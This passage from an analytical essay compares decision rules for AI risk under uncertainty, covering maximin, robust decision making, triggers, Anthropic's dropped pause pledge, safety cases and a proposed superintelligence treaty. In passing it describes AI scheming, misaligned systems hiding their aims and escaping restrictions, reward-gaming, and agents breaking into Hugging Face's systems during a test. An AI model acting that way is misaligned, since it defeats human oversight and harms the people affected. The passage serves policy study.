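Now suppose a less careful competitor might release a similar model while the developer is halted. In this future, proceeding loses 30, staged release 25 and halting 60. The worst loss from halting is now 60, while the worst loss from staged release is 25, so the best choice under maximin changes from halting to staged release. Staged release is still the best choice under minimax regret and equal weighting. Adding this one future changed the maximin result, even though nobody learned anything new about the hazard.

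Equal weighting has a similar weakness. Suppose we split the severe future in the original three into an engineered pandemic and a loss of control over AI, each with the same losses as before. The average loss is now 11.5 for staged release and 11.0 for halting, so under equal weighting the developer should halt.

Minimax regret also depends on the list of policies. Adding a policy that nobody following the rule would choose can change which policy it recommends. For example, the original table could include a fourth policy, a government seizure of all large data centres, which loses 40 if the hazard is absent or moderate but only 5 if it is severe. Its largest regret is 40, so it would not be chosen. But its small loss in the severe future raises the regret of staged release there to 13. Halting still has a largest regret of 10, so it becomes the recommended policy.

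Leaving a future out of the table has the same effect as treating it as impossible, and under maximin a single far-fetched future can determine the choice of policy. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) notes that 12 of the 15 scenarios behind an American list of emergency capabilities involved terrorism, which skewed the list towards that threat. A developer who publishes a table like this one should say who chose the futures and check whether the decision changes when critics add their own.

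Such tables can also mislead by treating the futures as independent of what the developer does. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), who runs the AI developer Anthropic, argues that the size of the risk depends on how people build AI, and objects to thinking of AI as a throw of dice with a fixed chance of disaster. If careless development makes a severe hazard more likely, a table that assumes each of the three futures is as likely under one policy as under another will make proceeding look better than it is.

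### Futures that nobody has listed

A future may also be missing because nobody has thought of it. Charles Manski's earlier research on climate policy applied minimax regret on the assumption that one of six climate models was correct. *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space* (Dominitz and Manski, 2026) says that nothing justifies this assumption and suggests two ways to loosen it.

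Standard decision theory treats each future as either possible or impossible. Dominitz and Manski would instead give each future a "degree of membership" between 0 and 1, which expresses how fully it belongs on the list of possible futures. Unlike probabilities, these weights don't have to add up to one, so a planner can raise one without lowering the others. To apply minimax regret, the planner multiplies each regret by the weight of its future. Suppose that, in the original table, "hazard absent" gets a weight of 0.5 and the other two futures get 1. The largest weighted regret of halting falls from 10 to 5, while that of staged release stays at 6, so under this rule the developer should halt.

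The weights also work with averages, but not reliably with maximin. If the table lists gains instead of losses, giving an impossible future a weight of zero turns every gain in it into zero, which makes that future the worst case for every policy.

Their other suggestion is to add a "residual state", a catch-all for every future that nobody has listed. Nobody can say what each policy would lose there, but a planner might be able to limit how much better one policy could turn out than another. If the only options are staged release and halting, their largest regrets in the three listed futures are 6 for staged release and 8 for halting. If the residual state has a weight of 0.1, and halting could turn out up to 100 units better there but never worse, staged release has a weighted regret of 0.1 × 100 = 10. This is more than halting's 8, so the developer should halt.

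This states precisely one argument for precaution, that unfamiliar options have more unpleasant surprises than familiar ones. But if halting could also turn out 100 units worse in the residual state, both policies would have a largest regret of 10, and the rule would no longer favour either. So someone who uses the argument against releasing a model has to explain why the bad surprises would come mostly from releasing it, since, as Sunstein objects, precautions have risks too.

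Dominitz and Manski admit that people may find it hard to put a weight on a catch-all, and they plan to study whether real decision makers find such weights useful. For AI risk, people seem likely to disagree about the weights as much as they do about the probabilities the weights would replace.

### Robust decision making

With the rules so far, decision makers choose from a fixed list of policies. In robust decision making, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the early 2000s, analysts test a policy against many possible futures to find out how it could fail, and then improve it. Its supporters contrast it with "predict-then-act" planning, in which officials identify the most likely threats and prepare for those. Mengesha and colleagues give the example of pandemic influenza, which topped the British government's risk register from 2008 to 2020. The preparations did not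 allow for people spreading a disease without symptoms, as happened with COVID-19.

The method works roughly as follows:

1. The people involved list the actions they could take, the things they can't control and the results they care about. Analysts build a model that connects these.
2. A computer generates hundreds or thousands of futures by combining different values of the uncertain quantities.
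3. The computer runs each policy through every future and records where it falls short of some minimum standard.
4. Analysts search these failures for conditions that they have in common.
5. Analysts revise the policy to cope with those conditions and run it again, until no revision seems worth its cost.

A toy model of staged release shows how this works. Suppose the policy causes a loss of 2 units, as in the table, plus h units for every month that misuse goes unnoticed. Nobody knows h, which could be from 0 to 10, or how long the developer will take to notice, which could be from 0 to 6 months. A total loss above 20 counts as a failure. If the futures cover both ranges evenly, staged release fails in about 34% of them. Every failure involves a delay of more than 1.8 months, which suggests improving the policy by detecting misuse sooner.

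After two months, the developer could automatically suspend access until it has checked for misuse. Suppose this limits the harm to two months' worth but adds another 3 units of loss in every future. The revised policy fails in about 18% of futures, all with h above 7.5.

Both percentages depend on the ranges the analysts chose, so neither is the probability of failure. For example, if the delay could be as long as 12 months, the original policy would fail in about 57% of futures. The more useful result is that the policy fails when detection is slow and harm is rapid. People who disagree about how likely that combination is can agree that it is the weak point, and then argue about whether protecting against it is worth 3 units.

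### Adaptive policies and triggers

The automatic suspension makes staged release an adaptive policy, one that changes as people learn more. It specifies what to watch, which observation will trigger a change, and who will then do what. For example, a flood authority might decide to raise a dike once the sea reaches a certain level, set low enough to leave time to build. According to Mengesha and colleagues, this approach already influences flood protection in the Netherlands and defence planning in the United States.

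A good trigger can be better than any fixed policy. Suppose the developer begins with staged release and halts if its monitoring reveals a severe hazard. If the trigger works perfectly and halting late adds 2 units to the loss from halting, the losses in the original three futures are 2, 8 and 14, and the largest regret is 2. But if the trigger fails to detect a severe hazard, the developer loses 18. If it goes off when there is no hazard, the developer halts and loses at least 10.

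Choosing a trigger means deciding how much evidence is enough to act. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, warns that false positives make people lose confidence in a trigger and press for a looser one, while false negatives let harm build up unnoticed.

Triggers can also fail when several people have to respond together. Mengesha cites experiments based on climate negotiations, in which players could avoid a catastrophe only if they jointly contributed enough. When the players didn't know where the threshold was, cooperation collapsed, even though they understood the stakes and would have preferred to cooperate. If AI companies disagree about which capability would be dangerous, each has less reason to expect the others to slow down when it does.

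### Proposals for AI governance

Robust decision making uses a model to test policies against a large number of possible futures. No one seems to have published a full application of it to AI governance, though some supporters have sketched one with simulated developers, regulators and users who each follow their own rules. The main obstacle is probably the model, which would be hard to test. Flood planners can check a river model against past floods, but nobody has a comparable record of how halting one company's work affects its competitors. Researchers have therefore borrowed parts of the method and used human judgement in place of the simulation.

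Mengesha and colleagues do this to work out what a government should be able to do in an AI crisis. They collected 28 scenarios involving loss of control, concentration of power, biological weapons or cyberattacks. To avoid picking only familiar ones, they chose three yes-or-no questions for each type of crisis, such as whether somebody intended the harm, and looked for scenarios with every combination of answers. They also listed 65 capabilities, such as containing a model that is already in use. For each capability in each scenario, they planned to rate whether it would be needed, whether a competent government could improvise it, whether anything could replace it, how much it would help and what side effects it would have. The ratings can then be used with several decision rules, including ones that resemble maximin.

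So far they have rated only 13 of the 65 capabilities, each at most twice. Mobilizing government institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most of the rules. The exception was a rule that counted only capabilities able to change the course of a crisis. Mobilizing institutions met that standard in 4% of scenarios, while containing a model in use met it in 32%, more than any other capability. The team also judged that governments would generally have to prepare 12 of the 13 capabilities in advance.

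If more raters confirmed these rankings, a government could start on coordination before it had agreed on the odds of each crisis or even on a decision rule. For now, Mengesha and colleagues treat the results as tentative. They also admit that their choice of scenarios implicitly weights the results. Their scores are shares of scenarios, so each scenario counts equally, and when several fitted the same combination of answers, the team kept the more severe ones. Another team's set of scenarios could produce a different ranking. The method also doesn't include triggers, so it can suggest what a government should have ready but not when to invest in it.

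Mengesha's paper on the coordination gap deals more directly with triggers. It proposes a Scenario Response Registry, in which a public authority would describe possible crises, and AI developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would file their plans for each. Each plan would state what triggers a response, what the organisation would do and what resources it would commit. Two companies that disagree about how likely a model is to escape could still compare their plans for an escape, and might discover that each expects the other to shut down the servers.

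Promises like these are easy to make, so Mengesha suggests that companies could post bonds and lose the money if they failed to act on their own triggers. Mengesha also expects companies to resist, because a published trigger limits what their managers can decide later.

### If-then commitments in practice

AI developers have already tried triggers in their safety policies. In an if-then commitment, a developer promises to introduce certain safeguards if its models reach a given dangerous capability. OpenAI's High and Critical levels work this way. Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI.

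Anthropic calls its version the Responsible Scaling Policy. It matched capability thresholds with increasingly strict sets of safeguards, known as AI Safety Levels, and included a pledge to pause if the safeguards weren't ready. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original text as saying that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if the company's models outgrew its safety procedures.

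Such a commitment depends on recognising when a capability has arrived, though not on predicting when it will. Recognising this proved harder than Anthropic expected. In May 2025 it activated its third level of safeguards, which mainly protect against misuse of its models for chemical and biological weapons. Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, explains that the company could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low, but more than nine months later still had no compelling evidence that it was high.

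Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, but this was not enough to show that they were dangerous. A large laboratory trial that the company supported also gave ambiguous results. Anthropic (2026) describes this situation as a "zone of ambiguity".

Anthropic introduced the safeguards despite the ambiguity, accepting what it considers a reasonable burden. Letting an ambiguous test result trigger a response is sensible when the burden is fairly small. A pause in development is a far greater burden, so it needs better evidence than the tests could provide.

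### Anthropic removes its pledge to pause

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced its policy with a version that no longer includes the pledge to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards. Anthropic still promises to keep its existing protections whatever its competitors do, but it now presents many of the stronger measures as recommendations for the whole industry. It also promised to publish a report on the risks from its models every three to six months, and a "Frontier Safety Roadmap" of non-binding goals.

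Anthropic says it made the change because it was hard to persuade other companies and governments to act on ambiguous evidence, and because American politics had turned towards competitiveness and growth. It also says the strictest safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve, and cites a RAND report that calls its highest level of security for model weights "currently not possible". As Williams and Freund explain, Anthropic also argues that if it slowed down alone, less responsible developers could take the lead.

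That last argument corresponds to the fourth future in the loss table, in which halting backfires. The old policy also accounted for it, with an escape clause in a footnote. The broader version of this clause allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic used to start with strict requirements that it could relax if others did less, but under the new policy it starts with weaker ones and will strengthen them if others do more or if it has a clear lead.

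Karnofsky, who led the revision and had helped METR develop the idea of such policies in 2023, adds that the pledge put pressure on the company's assessments. If Anthropic had declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, it would have had to pause or slow down, which would have hurt the company badly with little benefit to the public. Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that no model had crossed one, though he doesn't think the company made unreasonable judgements.

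This problem affects any trigger when the organisation that bears the burden of the response also decides whether the trigger has occurred. Anthropic could have kept the pledge and let an outside body judge whether the thresholds had been met. Karnofsky would probably still object, because he thinks a company pausing alone on ambiguous evidence would appear to be raising a false alarm.

The change upset many people who had taken the pledge as binding. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers think Anthropic broke its commitments, and that some now regard all such promises from AI companies as worthless. A LessWrong commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalled hearing from Anthropic employees on more than a dozen occasions that the policy bound the company. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic was responsible for this impression.

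Williams and Freund think that dropping the pledge makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. They also think a pause would have convinced people that the company took the danger seriously, and they doubt that a published report would get the same reaction. They worry that other companies will weaken their own policies without becoming more open in return. Still, they came to view the new policy more positively as they studied it, mainly because they think the Roadmap and the risk reports make the company more open and partly compensate for the lost pledge. The loss worried them less than it worried others, partly because they already thought a pause was unlikely. They also prefer honesty about constraints to a promise the company wouldn't keep.

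An empty promise is worth little, but that doesn't justify letting a company rewrite its triggers whenever it likes. An adaptive policy has to allow for revision, since nobody can foresee every circumstance, but it could also set rules for revisions, such as requiring several months' notice or an outside panel's approval. Those rules would make it easier for outsiders to tell whether a company had changed a trigger because of new evidence or because the trigger had become inconvenient.

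Karnofsky expects ambitious but achievable goals to motivate Anthropic better than the old requirements did. There is a little evidence for this. One Roadmap goal was for Anthropic to become at least as good at finding ways around the safeguards on chemical and biological weapons as all the outsiders it pays to look for them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company reached this goal in October 2026, about three months early. However, Anthropic assessed the result itself and had expected from the start to be able to reach the goal.

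In November 2026 Anthropic slowed its AI development, though no pledge required it to. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company paused the general release of new advanced models and delayed the early training of its next one by six weeks, until January. Amodei called the delay proactive, not a response to any particular danger. The company will review its progress in January and extend the delay if it isn't satisfied, according to Tahiti Infos' *Anthropic a ralenti le rythme de développement de ses nouveaux modèles d‘IA*.

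Removing the pledge therefore didn't stop Anthropic from pausing. But Anthropic itself decided to pause, and it also judges whether it has made enough progress to resume. A competitor or regulator would find it hard to plan around such a pause. Mengesha's registry of published triggers is meant to solve this problem.

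## Case-by-case judgement

When Anthropic slowed its development in November 2026, it based the decision on its circumstances rather than on a published trigger. Case-by-case judgement turns this into a general approach. On this view, no single rule fits all AI risk claims, because they differ in their evidence, in whether a mistake can be undone and in the action at stake. People should therefore decide each claim on its particulars and record their reasons.

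Case-by-case judgement differs from intuition because the reasons are recorded. Suppose two officials each refuse to let a company publish a model's weights. The first says only that it felt too dangerous. The second writes that the one large trial was inconclusive, that the weights couldn't be taken back once published, and that the company could serve most users through its own website. The second official may still be wrong, but other people can check each reason. If a later trial rules out a large effect, they will know which part of the decision to reconsider.

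### The argument for judging each case

The argument has four premises:

1. AI risk claims differ in the quality of the evidence, the reversibility of a mistake and the burden of the proposed action.
2. Each of these differences should affect the decision.
3. Any rule simple enough to apply without judgement ignores some of them.
4. People who examine the particulars can take them into account.

The first two are hard to deny, since an identity check and a long halt need different evidence even when they rest on the same claim. The third is also plausible. The threshold formula F/(F + M) includes the costs of error, but estimating those costs for each action takes judgement.

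The history of safety regulation gives the third premise some support. Kaas and Habli (2024), in *Assuring AI safety*, describe how regulators of railways, nuclear power and petrochemicals used to rely on detailed technical standards. The standards couldn't keep pace with new technology, and companies concentrated on meeting them instead of understanding their own risks. After several major accidents, regulators kept the standards but also began to require each company to show that it had examined and controlled the risks of its own system. This history therefore favours adding judgement to rules more than replacing rules with judgement.

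The fourth premise is the weakest. Suppose a rule gives the wrong answer in 15 cases out of 100. A panel that judges each case might correct 10 of those mistakes but make 20 new ones where the rule was right, for a total of 25 mistakes. Nobody can make this comparison for AI risk claims, because most of them are still unresolved.

### Inconsistency, capture and unpredictability

Two panels can reach opposite decisions on the same evidence, and so can one panel in different months. The usual remedy is precedent, as in the courts, where anyone who decides a similar case has to follow the earlier decision or explain what is different. This makes decisions more consistent, but it can also repeat an early mistake, and precedents about AI models go out of date quickly.

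Capture by interested parties is a more serious problem. The more particulars count, the easier it is for a company to find one that favours it. It can point to its filters when the model is capable, and to the model's weaknesses when the filters are poor. Recording the reasons doesn't prevent this, because people with a strong interest in the answer can write persuasive ones. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes one form of this, "pathological coherence", in which an argument is coherent because the people making it left out whatever didn't fit. The paper suggests asking whether somebody has smoothed away the views of dissenting experts, and whether the argument works only because it defines the system too narrowly. In one of its exercises, decision makers imagine that they are saboteurs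 inside their own company and describe how they would bring about an unsafe decision.

Questions like these are most useful when the person asking has no stake in the answer, which is why independent review is valuable. A reviewer also needs enough access to check the evidence and the freedom to publish a disagreement.

The unpredictability of case-by-case judgement is harder to fix. A company working under a rule knows in advance what it has to show, but under case-by-case judgement it may finish a model and only then learn that the regulator wants another trial. Published precedents help only when a similar case has already been decided, and new AI capabilities keep producing cases that have no precedent. A regulator could at least set the procedure in advance, including who decides, by when and on what sort of evidence, so that only the outcome is left open.

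### Google DeepMind's choice between preparing and waiting

Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) explain in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* which risks from artificial general intelligence (AGI) Google DeepMind works on. For many risks, they would release a technology in stages, watch for harm and then fix what went wrong, since premature safeguards can backfire. They reject this approach for harms big enough to damage humanity significantly, because it would be too late to act after seeing one happen. But safeguards designed long before a capability exists rest on little evidence and may turn out to be useless (the evidence dilemma).

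Their compromise is to take the risks one at a time. For each, they either name research to do and safeguards to develop now, or defer the risk until more evidence about the relevant capability appears. That evidence may show that the worry was unfounded or suggest a better safeguard.

| Risk | Choice | Main reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Misuse, for example in cyberattacks | Prepare now | Early signs of the capability exist |
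| AI systems with concepts that people don't easily understand | Prepare now | People can probably supervise moderately stronger systems with help from AI |
| AI systems that speed up AI research by working as human researchers do | Prepare now | Plausible in the foreseeable future |
| AI systems that edit their own weights | Defer | Not expected in the foreseeable future |
| Goal drift, in which a model's goals change as it reasons during use | Defer | Such reasoning seems too weak so far |
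| Superintelligence | Defer | Nobody knows which new capabilities it would have |

The choice depends mainly on whether researchers can foresee how the capability would arise. Superintelligence could be the most harmful item in the table, but DeepMind defers it because nobody can yet say what to prepare for. Shah and colleagues leave it to society to decide which harms count as severe, though DeepMind decides which risks its own research will defer.

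Deferring work on a risk is safe only if the evidence arrives early enough to act on. Shah and colleagues assume that capabilities will not jump suddenly while computing power and research effort grow gradually, but they think progress could still become very fast in calendar time. Suppose a dangerous capability is three model generations away, the next generation will show the first clear sign of it, and a safeguard takes 18 months to develop. If generations are a year apart, researchers have two years after the sign, which is enough. If AI speeds up research so that generations are four months apart, they have only eight months, even though no generation made a bigger jump than before. Shah and colleagues expect AI to speed up safety research too, but they admit that in the longer term it might speed up capabilities more.

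Shah and colleagues' reasons for deferring goal drift show why it helps to write reasons down. One was that AI systems seemed likely to lag far behind people at learning new things on the spot. They cited ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles meant to be easy for people and hard for AI. Later models have done far better on the first version of these puzzles. This doesn't show that a model's goals will drift. They also deferred it because current designs limit how much step-by-step reasoning a model can do. But they had said it was important to keep monitoring learning on the spot, and the improvement is a good reason to review the deferral.

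### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes its parts as claims, evidence and the arguments that connect them. For example, a developer might claim that its model, with filters switched on, doesn't materially help novices build a virus. It could argue that the unfiltered model adds little to an internet search and that the filters stop most dangerous requests. A laboratory trial would be evidence for the first point, and attempts by hired testers to get past the filters would be evidence for the second.

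A safety case suits case-by-case judgement because it is an argument about one system in one use. Barrett and colleagues show how much the use matters with a fictional company, RobotCorp, which makes robots that work alongside people and wants an AI agent to write its code. Google DeepMind had argued in a published safety case that Gemini 2.5 could not cause severe harm inside Google by scheming, or covertly pursuing its own goals. RobotCorp can't simply reuse that safety case, because it relies on Google's internal oversight, which a customer doesn't have. Barrett and colleagues also took "severe" to mean more than $1 billion in damage, whereas RobotCorp wants to keep its losses below $10 million.

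According to Kaas and Habli, the claim in a safety case is descriptive, though it may be false. For example, someone might call an elevator safe enough because its cables are 100 times as strong as the load requires. Whether the cables should be 1,000 times as strong is a value judgement, which somebody already made when setting the requirement. Kaas and Habli concede that values also influence how people interpret the evidence, so description and value judgement are harder to separate in practice.

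A safety case therefore needs a standard to meet, and it is hard to set one without knowing what a failure would do. People know what happens when an elevator falls, but Lee and colleagues point out that with AI, people mostly have to infer the severity of harms that haven't happened yet. They think it helps to compare a system with an explicit baseline. A developer can then argue that a model is no more dangerous than an internet search, without saying how dangerous a search is. But if the model is slightly more dangerous, somebody has to decide how much more is tolerable, and people who disagree about how bad an epidemic would be will disagree about that too.

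RobotCorp ran into the same difficulty. Its safety case aimed for a probability of 1 in 10,000. The team listed where this number came from among the things the decision maker did not understand, and noted that the decision depended on the number.

A safety case also deals mostly with one of the two errors. It can show that using a system is safe enough, but not what people would lose by refusing to use it.

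### A record of the decision and its errors

The method that Barrett and colleagues tried on RobotCorp adds a description of the decision. The description covers who decides, what the decision is for, what follows from each error, whether the decision can be reversed, and why people are considering it instead of another. The safety case and its supporting analyses form a second part of the record.

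In a third part, the decision makers state that they understand all this well enough to decide, and list what they don't understand. For each gap, they say how well they understand the matter and whether the decision depends on it. RobotCorp's decision maker doesn't need to know the internal design of Gemini 2.5, so that gap can remain. If the decision does depend on a gap, they can close it, rely on someone they have good reason to trust, or treat it as a reason not to decide.

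For RobotCorp, one such gap was what it would lose by declining or delaying the deployment. The team recorded that the decision maker did not understand this loss at all and that the decision depended on it. The third option doesn't work well here, because not deciding also delays the deployment, and RobotCorp would incur the loss without understanding it.

The team found a better approach, which was to narrow the decision. RobotCorp would decide only whether to pay for more controls and evidence, and would leave the decision about deploying the agent for later. The price of more controls and evidence is much easier to estimate than the harm a scheming agent could cause. However, the team worried that this approach could lead to an endless series of similar decisions if AI tests never become good enough.

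The trial had four participants and ran for 12 weeks. It produced tests of a decision maker's understanding, but no one has taken them yet, so it is unclear whether the method improves decisions.

### The proposed treaty against superintelligence

Barrett and colleagues also sketched how the method would apply to a much harder case. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligence built with current techniques would kill everyone. They propose a treaty under which countries would neither develop it nor permit work that materially advances towards it. The decision belongs to several heads of government at once, and its purpose is to avoid human extinction. The record lists both errors:

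| Decision | Consequence if it is wrong | Can it be reversed? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Don't sign, and continue development | Human extinction | Yes, countries could sign later |
| Sign, and halt development | Countries lose economic, military, political, scientific and medical benefits, and may fall behind those that don't sign or comply | Yes, countries could withdraw |

Putting the two errors side by side is useful, but the last column is too optimistic. Countries can sign later only if nobody has built a superintelligence in the meantime. As Barrett and colleagues summarize the book, the first lethal failure is final, and a misaligned system hides its aims until it is too late to stop it. If that is right, the chance to sign could disappear without warning. Withdrawing from the treaty would let research restart, but it would not bring back people who died waiting for a cure that the halt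 had delayed.

The record also doesn't include the size of the losses in the second row. Falling behind a rival could mean slower growth or military defeat, and if a government can't tell which, it will struggle to compare that loss with even a small chance of extinction.

The method helps more with separating the claim from the decision. Barrett and colleagues break the book's claim into four parts: that superintelligence is reachable with current techniques, that it would not share human aims, that it would overpower human control, and that the first failure would be irreversible. Even if all four are true, countries should sign a treaty only if it is also the best way to prevent the catastrophe and they need to act now. Barrett and colleagues think the book argues for these last two points much less fully.

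They also examine what this way of posing the question leaves out: catastrophes caused by weaker systems, steps that one country could take alone, and other training methods that might produce safer AI. A government that rejects the treaty could still have good reason to act on one of these.

They did not complete the decision makers' statement of understanding for the treaty. A head of government would have to rely on experts, but no expert has experience with a kind of system that doesn't exist yet. They also suspect that nobody could dismiss all the serious objections to the book's argument. For systems that don't exist yet, they recommend decisions that increase understanding, such as gradual deployment. That is good advice if the early steps are safe, but Yudkowsky and Soares want to ban steps towards superintelligence because nobody knows which one would be fatal. Whether the early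 steps are safe is therefore part of the question the treaty raises, and the advice assumes that they are.

### Anthropic's finding on Claude Opus 5.5

For example, Anthropic records the reasons for its judgements about biological and chemical weapons. It uses two capability thresholds, described in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. A model at CB-1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, and a model at CB-2 could functionally replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons.

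On 22 September 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and announced that it was treating the model as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. According to the *System Card* (2026), Anthropic did so because Opus 5.5 differed only modestly in tests from Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had already judged to be below CB-2, and because the new model still had several of the weaknesses that had ruled out CB-2 for Mythos 5.1. These weaknesses limit the model's ability to stand in for scarce experts. Anthropic gave Opus 5.5 the same expanded biological safeguards as Fable 5 and Fable 5.1.

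The finding relies heavily on uncertain precedents. Anthropic held its judgement on Mythos 5.1 "with some uncertainty", and its June system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had described the CB-2 decision on Mythos 5 as much less clear than for previous models. Modest differences can also add up. If each model is 5% better than the last, the fifth successor is about 28% better than the original, although no single comparison looks alarming. Anthropic partly avoids this problem by checking for particular weaknesses as well as overall similarity.

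Precedents make it easier to notice apparent inconsistencies. In July, Anthropic had also placed Claude Opus 5 between the two thresholds, but with less restrictive biological filters than Fable 5. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 5*, accepted the reasoning from earlier models but asked why Fable needed stricter filters if Opus 5 didn't, given that Opus 5 looked slightly better at virology. Anthropic attributed the difference to Opus 5 wasting effort checking its own work and misjudging how much a task required. Outsiders can argue about whether that reason is good enough because Anthropic published it along with the result.

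The threshold has also changed. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, CB-2 used to cover models that could help moderately resourced teams that had expert support. The newer wording requires a model to substitute for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but it sounds harder to reach. In June, Anthropic thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers but still placed it below CB-2, which would have been harder to defend under the older wording.

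Independent review of Opus 5.5 was limited. Before release, METR had ten business days of access and used five tasks to test whether the model would accelerate AI research. It did not set out to verify compliance with any of Anthropic's thresholds, so its work provides little evidence about the biological finding. Anthropic could also edit METR's summary, although METR approved the final text.

The system card's executive summary attributes the finding to the model's weaknesses and doesn't estimate the harm from either error. Anthropic has nevertheless had to deal with false alarms. Constantin's *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the company cut the number of biology requests Fable 5 blocked by about 85%, while still barring work in areas such as virology and toxicology that could also help attackers. Organisations can apply to a verification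 programme if the Opus 5.5 safeguards hinder their research, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026). Both measures reduce the harm from false alarms without requiring anyone to settle how dangerous the model is.

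## Agnosticism and waiting for evidence

Even a careful case-by-case review may not establish whether a risk claim is true. An agnostic then suspends judgement, which is reasonable but doesn't settle what to do in the meantime.

### Three meanings of "agnostic"

A person who claims to be agnostic about whether AI will cause human extinction could mean any of these:

- They neither believe nor disbelieve it (suspending belief).
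- They won't say how probable it is (refusing a probability).
- They don't want anyone to act on it yet (declining to act).

People can suspend belief about a risk, or decline to give it a probability, and still take precautions against it. A hiker who finds an unfamiliar mushroom may have no opinion on whether it is poisonous and no idea of the odds, but is still right not to eat it, because liver failure would be much worse than missing a snack.

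Declining to act is a choice with consequences, whatever a person believes. If a developer does nothing about a possible hazard in a model already on sale, people go on using the model without extra safeguards. Someone unsure whether a mushroom is poisonous can safely leave it alone, but people often disagree about which option is the equivalent for AI.

### Could a real extinction risk be invisible to science?

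In *Extinction Risks from AI*, Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024) suspend belief because, they suggest, current scientific methods might be unable to detect the risk even if it is real.

Nobody should test the claim directly by building a possibly lethal AI. Kovarik and colleagues point out that less direct experiments typically require powerful AI too, so they also add to any risk. The alternative is to study a simplified theoretical model.

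Kovarik and colleagues want to study an extreme version of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Their version says that virtually any goal, pursued far enough, would lead to human extinction. The usual argument is that people can't specify exactly what they value, so a powerful AI will have a slightly wrong goal. On this argument, the AI will then have a reason to take apart its surroundings for resources, including things people need to live, and it will get around any restrictions. Kovarik and colleagues take no position on whether the hypothesis is right, but ask what a model would have to contain to test it.

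They explain the approach with an example in which Alice aims a rocket at the Moon and Bob objects that the Moon will have moved by the time the rocket arrives. A model for checking Bob's objection can be wrong about many things, but it has to include the Moon's motion. If the Moon stands still in the model, a successful landing there doesn't address his objection.

By the same reasoning, a model for checking the extinction argument has to meet at least five conditions:

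1. Concepts such as "harm" can't be built in as basic parts. If the AI just chooses between actions labelled "help" and "harm", the model leaves out the difficulty of specifying what people value.
2. The AI can modify or dismantle almost anything around it.
3. Some outcomes represent human extinction.
4. The AI has some way around its restrictions, such as persuading people, copying itself, tampering with the restriction or doing something its designers didn't foresee.
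5. Whoever designed the model was mainly trying to make it a reasonably accurate picture of the world.

A rigorous conclusion also requires experts to work out the best strategy for the AI in the model. They can do this for some versions of poker, but each of the five conditions seems to make it harder. A perfect simulation of the world would meet all five, but nobody could work out the AI's best strategy in it.

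Kovarik and colleagues offer the best reply themselves when they allow that researchers might split the question into smaller ones and study each with a manageable model. In one well-known case, an AI playing a boat-racing game found an exploit that involved going in circles. The result is some evidence that an AI can pursue its goal in ways its designers didn't foresee, even though nothing in the game could represent extinction.

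Evidence can also come from real accidents. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the United Nations' scientific panel on AI, said researchers had long named three conditions for losing control of an AI: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it, and an environment that allows it. According to Hindustan Times' *UN panel raises questions about the way AI models are currently trained*, Bengio thinks all three occurred together in a real system that summer.

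This evidence came without a catastrophe, but it exists only because a company had built agents capable of the attack, which is the danger Kovarik and colleagues describe. It also has little bearing on their hypothesis, which concerns an AI with unlimited power to pursue its goal. They admit that such an AI may never be achievable. Their argument is a good reason to suspend judgment about the extreme claim, but a much weaker reason to think that nobody can learn about the hazards of the next few models.

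### The dispute over extinction probabilities

Governments can ask forecasters to estimate the risk, but Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that governments shouldn't base policy on the estimates. They think a government that restricts people's freedom because of a probability must be able to justify the number to those people, though they don't object in principle to giving a unique event a probability. They consider experience, theory and judgement as possible justifications.

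Insurers estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, a group statisticians call a reference class. Extinction from AI has no good reference class. People have suggested animal extinctions and the industrial revolution, but neither shows whether anyone will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

A theory can sometimes make up for a lack of direct observations. No one has seen an asteroid destroy civilization, but scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and can model how much rarer larger ones are. There is no comparable model of technological progress and politics.

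The remaining option is to rely on the judgement of people with a good forecasting record. Narayanan and Kapoor discuss a 2022 forecasting tournament in which participants estimated the probability of extinction from AI by 2100. The AI experts' median estimate was 3%, and the middle half of their estimates ranged from 0.25% to 12%. The specialist forecasters' median was 0.38%. The participants spent months trying to persuade one another, but few changed their minds.

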